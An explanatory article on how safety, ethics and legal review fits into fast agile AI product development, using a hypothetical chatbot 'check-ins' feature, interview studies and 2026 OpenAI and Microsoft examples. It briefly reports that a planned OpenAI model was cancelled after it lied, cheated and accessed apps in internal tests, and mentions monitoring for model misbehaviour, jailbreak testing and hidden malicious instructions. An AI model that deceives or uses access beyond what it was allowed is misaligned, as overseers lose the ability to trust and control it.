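# Multidisciplinary safety review and fast product development at AI companies

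## What safety review and product sprints are

A multidisciplinary safety review assesses an AI model or feature before release, drawing on policy, ethics, law or social science as well as engineering. It informs the release decision, which is whether to ship the model or feature, ship it with changes, restrict it, delay it or cancel it. The reviewers are lawyers, ethicists, psychologists, sociologists, policy analysts and specialists in particular countries. Some work for the developer and others advise it from outside.

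Product teams at the same companies commonly work in sprints, which are short, fixed periods, usually two weeks, at the end of which the team aims to have something usable. Sprints belong to agile development, a family of methods for building software in small steps and adjusting to customers' reactions. The *Principles behind the Agile Manifesto*, a founding text of the movement, call for working software every "couple of weeks to a couple of months", preferably at the shorter end. Scrum is the best-known agile method. The *Scrum Guide*, written by its inventors, Schwaber and Sutherland (2020), limits a sprint to one month but does not require the customary two weeks.

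### One feature from idea to launch

A hypothetical company runs a chatbot on a model licensed from a larger developer. Someone there proposes that when a user tells the chatbot about a bad day, it should send a "check-in" message the next morning asking how things are.

The idea goes onto the product backlog, an ordered list of everything the team might build. A product owner sets the order. Schwaber and Sutherland write that the product owner is "one person, not a committee", and that anyone who wants the list changed has to convince that person. Under plain Scrum, then, a psychologist worried about check-ins has the same standing as a salesperson with a request.

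Next the team decides how little it can build. Eric Ries, the entrepreneur who popularised the term "minimum viable product", defined it as a product with "just those features and no more" that some early adopters will pay for and comment on (reprinted in InfoQ's *The Minimum Viable Product*, 2009). Nivi (2009), who interviewed Ries, gave an advertisement, a slide and a web page as typical examples, which often take a day or a week to make. The team adds more once it knows that somebody wants the product. According to Stanford eCorner's *Building the Minimum Viable Product* (2009), Ries told entrepreneurs to expect a first product about one-eighth as robust as they would like.

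For check-ins, the minimum is a way to spot the bad day, a message and a phone notification. By this logic, an off switch, an age check and a plan for users who reply that they want to die are all extras, because the team can find out without them whether people open the message. A chatbot feature also differs from a web page in a way that matters a good deal for safety. The first version of check-ins may do little, but users can reply with anything, and the full model will respond.

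The work might then run like this:

- *Weeks 1–2.* The team writes instructions that get the model to pick out bad days from the previous day's chats. Employees try it on their own conversations.
- *Weeks 3–4.* The team adds the notification and a store of one-line notes about each user ("argued with her sister, felt hopeless").
- *Weeks 5–6.* The team runs an A/B test, a comparison of two product versions by showing each to a different random group of users. One per cent of users get check-ins, another one per cent do not, and the team compares how many in each group come back the next day.
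- *Weeks 7–8.* Engineers fix bugs, translators put the messages into eleven languages, and the marketing department books an announcement for the Thursday of week eight.

That Thursday is the launch date. By week seven several departments have planned their own work around it, so moving it disrupts those plans as well as taking up the engineers' time.

It is hard to say when "before release" is in these eight weeks, because strangers start receiving check-ins in week five, three weeks before the date that everyone calls the launch. A reviewer who starts in week seven starts before the announcement but two weeks after the first users got access. Scrum's sprint review, a meeting near the end of each sprint where the team shows its work to interested colleagues, does not settle the question much either. Schwaber and Sutherland write that it "should never be considered a gate to releasing value",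 and a team may release finished work before the meeting.

Scrum also forbids changes during a sprint that would endanger its goal, and only the product owner can cancel the sprint. A reviewer who finds a serious problem on the third day can try to renegotiate the work with the product owner or wait for the next planning session.

The one place in Scrum for a firm safety requirement is the "definition of done", a written list of quality measures that work must meet before it is released. A company can set one definition that all its teams must treat as a minimum. It could include a line such as "a lawyer has approved the use of personal data". Without that line, a team can follow Scrum without consulting a lawyer.

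### Two calendars

The model behind check-ins follows a separate schedule. A developer spends months training and testing a new model before releasing it. Product teams at the developer and its customers then build features on it in sprints.

OpenAI's releases in 2026 show how quickly an AI company can now release new models. The company gave a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, and released them generally on 9 July, according to a post on its community forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*. It released GPT-6 Astra, a more powerful flagship, eight weeks later, on 3 September. On 22 September, nineteen days after Astra and so within the length of two ordinary sprints, OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs*, described these as less powerful models for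 common business tasks, at half the price of their predecessors or less. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but called the release off over the model's behaviour in internal tests, as Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported from *The Wall Street Journal*.

The schedules overlap whenever a new model goes into an existing product. Gangwar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new GPT-6 Sol and Luna models are faster, better* that Sol and Luna were available to subscribers in ChatGPT Work and Codex, two existing products, on the day of the announcement. A company that had reviewed a feature on the old model could end up running it on a new one, with the same name and screens but somewhat different replies.

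A price drop can also revive a feature that a company had shelved as too expensive. The feature can go back on the backlog the day a cheaper model comes out, with no warning to the reviewers. Franzen gives Luna's rates as $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. If a check-in takes 2,000 tokens of old conversation and produces a 100-token message, a million check-ins cost about $250 on Luna and about $5,000 on Sol, where the rates are $2 and $10.

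The people who review a model have to judge a general-purpose system before they know what anyone will build on it. Nobody at the larger developer has heard of check-ins, for example. The people who review a feature know its use and audience, but they have to accept the model largely as it is.

### What each discipline adds

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. From a good one, the check-ins team could learn that the model recognises a bad day 92 per cent of the time in English, but not whether the team is allowed to look for bad days or how the messages affect the people who get them.

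Law and policy deal with permitted uses. Lawyers read the statutes and the contract with the model's developer, while policy staff apply the company's own rules on what its products may do. European data protection law, for instance, has stricter rules for health data than for most other personal data. On check-ins a lawyer would ask: *is a stored note that a user felt hopeless on Tuesday health data, and did the user agree to our keeping it?*

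Ethics deals with which trade-offs are acceptable. The model can miss someone in distress, or it can send a solemn message to someone who was joking, and a setting that reduces one error will usually increase the other. A benchmark gives both error rates at every setting, and somebody still has to pick one. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, describe engineers who, when offered tools for measuring a model's fairness, wanted a pass mark: "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often neither the law nor anything else supplied a clear answer. An ethicist would ask of check-ins: *how many unwelcome messages about a private matter are we prepared to send in order to reach one person in trouble?*

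Psychologists study long-term effects on individuals, and sociologists study them on groups and relationships. The A/B test in weeks five and six measures whether users come back the next day, so a lonely user who returns every morning because nobody else asks how they are counts as a success. Psychologists and sociologists would ask whether, after three months of check-ins, users confide in friends and family more or less than before. The project lasts two months, which is too short to answer that.

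Regional experts look for local harms, the ones that depend on a country's laws, customs or politics and that a team elsewhere is unlikely to think of. Some families share a phone. In some countries homosexuality is a crime, and a morning message asking how the conversation with a boyfriend went may appear on a locked screen for anyone to read. A regional expert would ask: *in which of our launch countries could this notification put the user in danger if a relative saw it first?*

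Job titles don't reliably show whether a review covered this ground. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed, most of them ethics workers at technology companies, had backgrounds ranging from computer science to the humanities and titles such as "Researcher", "Engineer" and "Program Manager". Someone judging a review after the fact will learn more from the questions the reviewers asked the product team and the answers they got.

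### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Large developers also run separate technical tests, with their own rules, of whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, for instance through cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for such tests, sets two capability thresholds. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model that reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from several departments, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

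GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On the day of release, OpenAI published a seven-point summary of its safety work, *Safety overview* (2026). Nearly all of it concerns technical testing of cyber capabilities, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its restrictions), and whether monitoring systems can catch the model misbehaving. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. One sentence concerns users under 18. Because the summary condenses a longer document, it is weak evidence about which specialists OpenAI consulted, but it shows which results the company put first.

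The two kinds of work overlap. Both may use red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully, and both would examine how the model responds to a user who mentions suicide. Yet a model could pass every test in that summary and still be unsuitable for check-ins, because the problems with check-ins come mostly from the stored notes, the notifications and the habit they may create. Conversely, a lawyer or sociologist reviewing check-ins is unlikely to discover that the model can break into a bank.

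A capability threshold also has a practical advantage over most findings from the other disciplines, because the company has written down in advance what it will do if a model crosses it. The company has no such rule for a finding like "this may make lonely people lonelier."

### The five release decisions

Some findings are launch-blocking, meaning they stop a release until the team resolves them. Others lead to a mitigation, which is a change meant to reduce the harm, such as a filter, retraining or an access limit. Either way, the company makes one of five decisions, and OpenAI made each of them within a two-month period.

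In August, OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model to add testing and security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, said the model needed stronger safeguards before release. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying users to follow within days, and reserved the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

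| Decision | What it could mean for check-ins | OpenAI, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | Launch in week eight as built | GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| Ship with changes | Add an off switch, and a crisis line for replies about suicide | GPT-6 Astra, with stronger cyber safeguards |
| Restrict | Adults only, in three countries | Astra's first days, for selected organisations |
| Delay | Wait for the three-month study | Astra in August |
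| Cancel | Drop the feature | GPT-6.1 Astra |

These decisions are less distinct than the table rows suggest. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled, while the Associated Press story in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that it was delayed. "Ship" is the hardest decision to interpret from outside, because a launch looks the same whether reviewers examined the product and found nothing or were never asked to review it.

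### The dispute over timing

Reviewers complain that product teams involve them too late to make a difference. Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that this often happens once the model is trained and the launch is close. By then, only small changes are possible. Product teams reply that late review takes time they do not have, and that reviewers often do not know the product well enough to say what should change.

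Both complaints could be fair about the same meeting. Suppose a psychologist first sees check-ins in week seven and objects that the chatbot keeps a record of people's worst days. Her objection is good, and addressing it would mean rebuilding the store of notes from weeks three and four. But suppose she also believes that the company saves whole conversations, when it saves one line. The engineers will spend the meeting correcting her and leave thinking that review wastes their time.

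Bringing her in earlier would help, though less than it seems. In week one the team has no store of notes for her to object to, only an idea it fully expects to change. Agile developers deliberately leave much of the design open, and the *Principles behind the Agile Manifesto* include welcoming new requirements "even late in development". A reviewer could fairly point out that her objection is a new requirement too. But the stated reason for welcoming changes is the customer's competitive advantage, and a product owner with a launch on Thursday may not see how her objection serves that.

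## Why fast development squeezes out ethics, policy and social science

Ethics workers describe other obstacles besides late review. A psychologist who saw check-ins in week one could still lack the power to change the feature, a realistic copy of it to test, and any reason to think that objecting would help her career. The most detailed accounts come from two sets of interviews from around 2022 and 2023.

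Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. Besides ethics workers, the researchers interviewed four people who worked in machine learning without an ethics role, to learn how colleagues saw ethics workers. They also spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics, and published their findings in June 2023.

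For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States between February and July 2023. The interviewees came from eight companies, five selling mainly to businesses and three running social media. Nineteen of the 26 were engineers or product and project managers who worked on ethics. The researchers left out legal and policy teams because they wanted to interview the people closest to the product.

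It is hard to say which way these samples are biased. People with a grievance may be keener to talk, but people whose lawyers told them not to talk may have had worse stories to tell. Both teams also found interviewees through other interviewees, who tend to know people with similar views. Neither sample is much use for judging how company lawyers fare.

Both teams describe what they found as decoupling, a sociological term for a gap between an organisation's stated policy and what it does, or between what it does and the results. Suppose the company behind check-ins has a published principle about protecting vulnerable users. If nobody consults a psychologist, the company is ignoring its policy. If a psychologist writes a careful assessment but the feature launches unchanged, the company has followed its policy without making users any safer. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially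 prone to reviews that change nothing, partly because the results of ethics work are hard to measure. Such reviews are also hard to spot from outside because the company has a real assessment to show.

### Late consultation and short planning horizons

At most of the companies that Ali and colleagues heard about, product teams did not have to ask for an ethics review, so review depended on somebody on the team thinking of it. A few interviewees worked at companies where every team had to file an impact assessment at the start of development and a committee had to approve sensitive uses.

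Some people never consult their company's fairness or responsible AI team. One director at a large company, whose products relied heavily on automation, told the researchers that he had never needed to consult the fairness team because the company was well managed, so "issues like that rarely surface." However, academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company, so the other five are unlikely to have consulted one. This was a small sample of acquaintances and may not be representative.

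Short planning horizons make this worse. Ahlawat and colleagues heard about product goals that ran from two weeks to three months, while ethics workers wanted to plan much further ahead so that they could anticipate problems and build up the means to deal with them. A team chooses its work every two-week sprint, and each time it has to weigh a three-month study of lonely users against work it could finish in that sprint. The team can put the study off for a year without anyone deciding against it.

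Product teams can fit a patch into a sprint. An applied scientist on an ethics team guessed that they choose "band-aid" solutions "9 times out of 10" when the responsible AI staff are not involved. Another interviewee described a blocklist of forbidden terms that a company added before public demonstrations of its new products, and which broke other systems at the company.

Some ethics workers had adapted to fast development. One had noticed that product teams nearly always thought about responsible AI at the very end, so this worker focused on fixes that a team could still make then and spent little time on recommendations such as collecting new data. Others agreed with the product team to schedule fixes over several releases. This keeps the launch on time, but the first users get the version with the fewest fixes.

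### No authority over the product

A product manager decides what a team builds and when, and at many companies fills Scrum's product owner role. According to Ali and colleagues, the product manager also controls most of what an ethics worker needs, such as money to relabel a faulty dataset and engineers' time to run a fairness test. An ethics team usually has no product of its own, so it has to ask the product manager for these resources.

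The applied scientist who complained of band-aids had joined a high-priority launch three months before it was due. Speaking to Ahlawat and colleagues, the scientist recalled instructions that included "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Yet the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Anyone judging a review from outside should therefore give little weight to the existence of such documents.

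The interviewees had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measurement rarely interferes with other people's work. The check-ins team would probably let a psychologist survey as many users as she liked, because a survey does not delay Thursday's launch or reduce the number of people who come back the next day. Conflict starts when she asks the team to remove the notification. One ethics team built a fairness metric into its company's A/B testing platform, where every engineer running a test would see it, but found it harder to get people to act on it.

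Ethics and product teams sometimes bargain. In one case, an ethics team wanted a generative AI product to restrict certain sensitive requests, but the product team refused because the ability to handle them was a selling point. The product team kept that ability and accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

Many interviewees could talk at length about the problems they had identified and the measurements they had developed, but knew little about what product teams finally decided. This suggests that anyone checking whether a review was real could ask reviewers what happened to their last three findings. A reviewer who does not know was probably supplying information for a decision that other people made without her.

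### Revenue and user goals

Many technology companies have a "North Star metric", a number such as revenue or monthly users that every team tries to raise. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed had been advised early on to get the chief executive to adopt an ethics measure as a North Star metric. He said that "would have just changed everything". Without one, quarterly goals got in the way of doing a good job, however much people wanted to.

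Such goals also set the standard of proof. A doctoral student who had interned at a company that depended on user engagement said his team's task was to find evidence that leaving the product alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong. The company's data systems were poorly suited to looking for it, and the question was also partly about the future.

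The check-ins team would face the same imbalance. Suppose that in the A/B test 44 per cent of users with check-ins come back the next day, against 41 per cent of those without. By week seven the team has measured the benefit, but the psychologist has only a plausible worry about what happens after three months. If the team takes her advice and nobody comes to harm, she will also struggle to show that the advice made a difference. An interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that arguments for ethics work carry less weight than a promise to "contribute 20% to our main goal metric".

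Some product teams also assumed that any fairness fix would make a model less accurate. An ethics worker in trust and safety, the department that handles abuse and harmful content, often encountered this fear and said it did not come true in practice. This is one person's experience, and a fix can have drawbacks other than lower accuracy.

### Reorganisations and poor access

People without formal authority have to rely on persuasion, and they are most persuasive among people who know them. One ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that before presenting results he found out who on the product team had the most influence, so he could get that person to attend. Another described taking care to message engineers often enough to get answers but not so often as to annoy them.

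Technology companies reorganise their teams frequently, which sets this work back. Ali and colleagues connect these reorganisations to agile development, which encourages companies to change direction readily. One former intern had three bosses in a three-month internship and could not find out what the company had already tried, so he risked repeating old projects. Reorganisations disrupt engineers too, but an engineer who moves still has the code and the right to change it, while an ethics worker may have to build new working relationships from scratch.

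Staff cuts have a similar effect. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues spoke to lost their jobs before the study began or after their interview. One company laid off a senior full-time ethics employee, and managers informally asked a volunteer to carry on some of the work.

Reviewers also struggle to get access to what they are reviewing. The same applied scientist said that product teams had not provided an interface that behaved like the product real users would see, so the only effective way to audit it was to write scripts that scraped its output. For check-ins, a reviewer with access to the model but not to the store of notes would be testing a chatbot with no information about its users' past, and could run a thousand conversations without finding the problem. Other interviewees found models with incomplete documentation whose original developers had left. One, a product manager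 in a machine-learning group, said that teams sometimes kept their release dates secret even from colleagues who were trying to plan reviews.

### Career risk

Companies promote people for improving metrics, so raising a concern that delays a launch can hurt the promotion prospects of both the person who raises it and the person who listens. A former employee of a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that pushing hard to slow a product down was "a risky thing to do", because the process had no place for it. The ethics worker who researched personalities left his previous company, where he had started the AI ethics work, after realising that if a serious problem came up near a launch, he would have to be the whistleblower, with no protection. He also described how the people who had to tell a team to stop were often too junior to make that decision.

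Interviewees said that the colleagues most committed to the work often came from groups that suffer discrimination, and that these colleagues risked more by speaking up. Some people were worried even about talking to academics, and four of the 25 interviewees refused to be recorded.

A written policy may not remove employees' fear of speaking up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that one developer's safety framework lets any employee raise concerns about violations but guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation.

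### Minimum viable ethics

Ethics workers still get changes made when they can present a concern as a legal requirement, a product defect or a public relations crisis. Other concerns rarely lead to changes. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product.

Legal requirements are the most effective argument for ethics work inside companies. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer calls something a regulatory requirement, that overrides any amount of disagreement among executives. Product quality is the next most effective argument. An interviewee in the Ali study very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and told them that she was there to help them make a better product. Crises briefly give ethics teams unusual power, and some of what they build then lasts. One engineer's method for distinguishing types of sensitive content,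 developed for use during periods of unrest, led to a broader project on such content.

Ethics work can stall when none of these arguments applies. A product manager who worked on fairness said that when there is no legal risk in the near or medium term and the fix would clearly hurt the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today." An engineer who wanted to promote better local content about civic life met resistance because such a "little sliver of content" would not advance the product team's main goals. Another team worked on explaining the company's models to users until its focus shifted to legal compliance. One member said the team was now doing right by the business, "and not for the people who are actually going to be using these products".

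Applied to check-ins, this would sort the reviewers' questions roughly as follows:

| Concern about check-ins | Argument available | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The stored notes may be health data | Legal requirement | The team changes the notes or asks for consent |
| The chatbot replies badly to a message about suicide | Product defect and possible scandal | The team fixes it before launch |
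| A notification could expose a gay user in a country with few customers | Few users affected | The team may put it off |
| Lonely users may come to rely on the chatbot | None, since reliance raises the return rate | No change |

The table is an extrapolation, but it suggests that fast development squeezes out some disciplines more than others. Lawyers warn of legal threats that executives already understand. Regional experts often raise problems that affect small groups of users, and sociologists often raise effects that nobody will see this quarter. The worst case is a harm that improves the metric, because the company then counts evidence of the harm as evidence of success.

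### Whether the problems have eased

Two earlier papers had described these problems. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) argued in *Owning Ethics* that ethics work in Silicon Valley conflicts with faith in technical solutions, meritocracy and the market. In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova and colleagues (2020) blamed weak decision-making structures in which nobody was accountable, and companies that chose ethics projects haphazardly in reaction to events.

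Practice has since improved a good deal, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, fairness testing was mostly the work of individual enthusiasts or a response to scandal, and developers sometimes discovered bias by accident. From 2023 on, many practitioners described established procedures, and some studies from 2024 and 2025 found teams considering bias while defining the problem a model should solve. This is evidence against the claim that review always comes late. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they felt that AI ethics had become more important.

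The shortage of time and support persists, however. Deng and colleagues found more than 120 papers, from the earliest to the most recent, reporting that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Two studies from 2024 and 2025 describe deadlines so tight that practitioners could check for bias only superficially. Attempts to bring in outside specialists failed because the budget was too small and the timelines did not match. The review also found repeated complaints of too few people in policy, design and user-facing roles.

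The count of more than 120 papers out of 161 does not measure how often the problem occurs, because a paper counts once whether one interviewee raised the matter or all of them did, and many of the researchers had set out to ask about obstacles. Nearly all the studies rely on what people said about their work. Only three of the 161 used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people doing their jobs, and two ran controlled experiments.

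The two interview studies have the same weakness. Ahlawat and colleagues label each finding with the interviewees who mentioned it, and the labels show how much of the evidence comes from a few people. One applied scientist supplied the remark that findings did not matter, the estimate about band-aids and the story about scraping. That person may well be right about all three, but the interviewer chose questions to suit each person's job, so we can't know whether the other 25 had no such trouble or were never asked. We also can't tell from these interviews what share of launches gets a late review.

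A company could track some of this itself. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest recording how often it approves a product change even though the change pushes a bias metric past its threshold.

Surveys produce numbers more easily, though they mostly measure opinions. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024, and its results are much more positive. Of the respondents who had developed AI systems, 68 per cent said they "always" or "often" considered ethical principles in their work. Among managers, 57 per cent thought their company built those principles into its products at least moderately effectively. Of the developers who answered a question about ethics-related risk assessments, about 65 per cent said their company carried them out.

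The survey respondents were rating their own work. Almost half were developers, and only five were ethicists or legal staff. Three of those five answered the questions for ethicists. Two of them thought their company did moderately well, and one chose "extremely ineffectively". Three people are too few to support a conclusion, but developers and ethics workers could easily give different accounts of the same company. For example, the director who had never needed the fairness team would presumably have given a favorable rating.

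All of this fieldwork also predates the release schedules of 2026. If three months before a launch felt too short in 2023, nineteen days between a flagship release and its follow-up probably feels too short now, although larger review teams and better tools may have made up some of the difference.

### The product managers' side

Most of the complaints above come from ethics workers, but Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) studied people who work on products. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, which Google helped fund, they interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, mostly at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs in several countries. They did this fieldwork before January 2025, when the paper first appeared.

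Ethics workers and engineers tend to see product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether their concerns count, but the product managers saw themselves as guardrails, upholding standards set by someone more senior. Some assumed that the ethical questions had been dealt with before anything reached them. "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this," one said. Those who worried about harm described the same incentives that ethics workers complain about. One said that promotions and rewards were "very tied to shipping stuff", and that stopping people from shipping without telling them how to proceed was a disaster for the company.

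If both groups are right about their own position, a concern can be passed along without reaching anyone who feels entitled to act on it. The ethics worker takes it to the product manager, who thinks it is a matter for leadership. According to people in the Ali study, leadership sets launch dates to beat investors' expectations.

The survey offers some evidence that product managers need backing from senior management. Respondents who reported clear incentives for responsible use were more likely to carry out audits, bias tests and red teaming. Incentives made no statistically significant difference to protecting private data, which one person can do with little effort. The odds that a respondent had done red teaming were about 14 times as high where the company had a policy on generative AI. The policy may not have caused the testing, since a company that takes the subject seriously is likely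 to have both. Only half the respondents were product managers and only a fifth worked in IT, so the figures apply at least as much to offices that use AI as to companies that build it.

The applied scientist who had so many complaints still defended leaving the decision with product managers. The scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues that product managers sometimes compromised ethics to move faster, but that "ultimately this is the right way for it to be done", because a model also has to be useful and affordable and somebody has to weigh everything together. Nine of the 26 interviewees saw their main contribution as providing good information and did not think they had the background to make the final decision. Some also thought it better to release a product as an experiment and see how people used it than to hold it back over risks that might never appear.

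This division of labour is reasonable if the person doing the weighing is neutral, but a product manager whose promotion depends on shipping is not, and neither is a reviewer who gets blamed for a scandal but never for a delay. The argument also depends on product managers knowing that they are making the decision, and many of those in the Berkeley interviews did not think they were.

Other practitioners doubt that there is much conflict. Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that most people on product teams were agreeable, and that reviews went well when a team asked for one while the product was still an idea. One interviewee thought that early engagement would remove most of the annoyance teams feel when major suggestions arrive late. On this view, the conflict is mainly a matter of timing, and a company can fix it by starting reviews earlier.

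That may be too hopeful. These good reports come from ethics workers, not the product teams they advised. Where review is voluntary, the teams that ask early are likely to be those that already care what it finds. Ethics workers admitted to spending more effort on such teams and sometimes giving up on indifferent ones. If a company required every team to consult early, the indifferent teams would have to take part too, and their product managers would still have quarterly targets to meet.

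## Where large developers place their reviewers

Even if every team had to consult early, the company would still have to decide whom the reviewers work for. Suppose the psychologist who worries about check-ins reports to the product manager for that feature. She will hear about it in week one, but the product manager can overrule her and writes her performance review. If she reports to a separate office, the product manager has no say over her promotion, but she may not hear about check-ins until the marketing department needs approval for the announcement.

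### The main arrangements

A central review office is a single department that product teams have to approach before a launch. Its staff can hold every team to the same standard, and once they have reviewed one feature that stores notes about users, they will recognise the next. However, they know a product mostly from what its team writes on a form, which tends to arrive when the team thinks the product is nearly ready. A central team without even a form has to go out and find products to work with. A member of one such team told Ahlawat and colleagues, "We had no actual responsibility for any product."

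An embedded reviewer is a specialist who works inside a product team. The psychologist would attend the planning meetings for check-ins, try the prototype and know that the company saves one line rather than whole conversations. But she would have no colleague in her field to tell her whether her worry was reasonable, and two embedded psychologists could easily hold similar features to different standards. The arrangement is also expensive, and a company with a hundred product teams is not going to hire a psychologist for each one, let alone a sociologist and an expert on Indonesia as well.

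Some companies instead lend reviewers to a team for one project. An applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues that their ethics team had tried this on its last few projects and that it had worked differently each time, with reviewers joining at different stages and seeing more of some products than of others. Other ethics teams sat in an engineering division and were not attached to any one product. They could still see what product teams were planning, which helped them choose the riskiest launches to work on in the next quarter.

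Another option is a central office with representatives in the product teams. The office writes the rules and handles the hard cases, and the representatives spot launches that need its attention. Security and privacy departments used such representatives, often called champions, before AI ethics teams did. A champion usually has another job on the team, so the arrangement costs little. But it depends on engineers with only some training to recognize sensitive data, such as a one-line note about an argument with a sister that might be health data.

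A cross-functional board brings together senior people from departments such as law, policy, security and engineering to judge a launch. It has more authority than a lone reviewer, and its members can settle a conflict between two disciplines in one meeting. But they are busy and rely on documents prepared by others, and some of them have launch targets of their own. A board can examine a few new models a year, but not every feature from a sprint.

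Outside advisers include academics, doctors, charities and testing firms. The product manager has no power over their careers, and they may know things that nobody at the company knows. But they see only what the company shows them, and the company can stop consulting them. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and cancelled it about a week later, after employees objected to one of the members.

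Placing reviewers involves a trade-off between independence and influence. Reviewers embedded in a product team learn of plans early but answer to the product's manager, while those in a central office are freer to object but tend to hear late. A company can reduce this conflict by having someone outside the product team decide an embedded reviewer's pay. For example, the psychologist could sit with the check-ins team while the head of the central office writes her performance review and takes up her objections. That would protect her salary, but after a year of working beside the engineers, she may want their feature to succeed as much as they do.

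### Microsoft

Microsoft has a central Office of Responsible AI and champions in its product groups. Senior leaders in each division connect the two. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the Responsible AI Council, which sits above these groups. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, the council's members are vice-presidents from every part of the business, and it holds quarterly oversight meetings. The responsible AI leaders also regularly brief a board committee.

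The office gives closer attention to what Microsoft calls sensitive uses. Three kinds of foreseeable use or misuse trigger this review:

- a serious effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as when a system decides who gets healthcare first
- significant physical or psychological injury
- a restriction of human rights, such as cameras in public places that discourage people from assembling

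Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains that teams have to notify the office of such uses. Check-ins would probably qualify under psychological injury, but someone on the team would have to recognize that before notifying the office.

They would also fall under Microsoft's new Sensitive Interactions Policy, which covers open-ended conversation, memory and personalisation from one session to the next. Microsoft requires teams to use techniques that keep a system from behaving too much like a person, and to set boundaries that help users avoid "emotional entanglement". Young users get stronger protection. A psychologist who says that check-ins may make lonely people lonelier can cite this policy in support.

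Microsoft's best published example of a multidisciplinary review is its review of Copilot Health, a chatbot to which people can bring health questions, medical records and data from wearable devices. The product team worked with the Office of Responsible AI and identified two main risks. The chatbot might rely on poor sources, or it might answer without knowing enough about the user. Someone who asks about calf pain, for instance, may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which makes a blood clot more likely. The team therefore designed the chatbot to ask follow-up questions. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, judged the product's safety, clarity and tone. Disability and accessibility specialists joined early in development. In May 2026 Microsoft opened the product to selected adults in the United States.

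The review of Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, was more technical. The sensitive-uses team and Microsoft's red team focused on jailbreaks, malicious instructions hidden in documents, harmful content and accuracy. But one of the safeguards, Cowork's refusal to assess an individual employee's performance, concerns fairness at work. Microsoft chose both cases for its own report, so they are more likely to show the process at its best than as it usually works.

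It is unclear how far the office can block a launch. Microsoft says that the office provides "guidance", and its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes "hands-on counseling". But the company has also said that it declined to build or deploy certain applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* (2023), so somebody there can evidently refuse. Whether that person works in the office or in the business matters a great deal to a reviewer, but it is not clear from the company's accounts. The accounts also don't explain where a team or a reviewer could appeal, and a council that meets quarterly would be too slow for a team launching within days.

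Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) gives executives the final decision on models that might pose severe risks, based on a written recommendation. It has two useful protections for independence. Experts outside the model's development team decide whether to bring in outside evaluators, so developers cannot avoid a test by declining to arrange it. Employees can also report concerns anonymously, and Microsoft promises to protect them from retaliation. But the framework covers dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and leaves risks that depend on local culture, law and use to the wider programme.

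Microsoft also uses outsiders for ordinary testing. Over the past year it worked with ten firms that do general risk testing and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe dangers such as biological weapons. It is setting up an alliance with 18 universities on six continents, partly to bring regional specialists into its red teaming.

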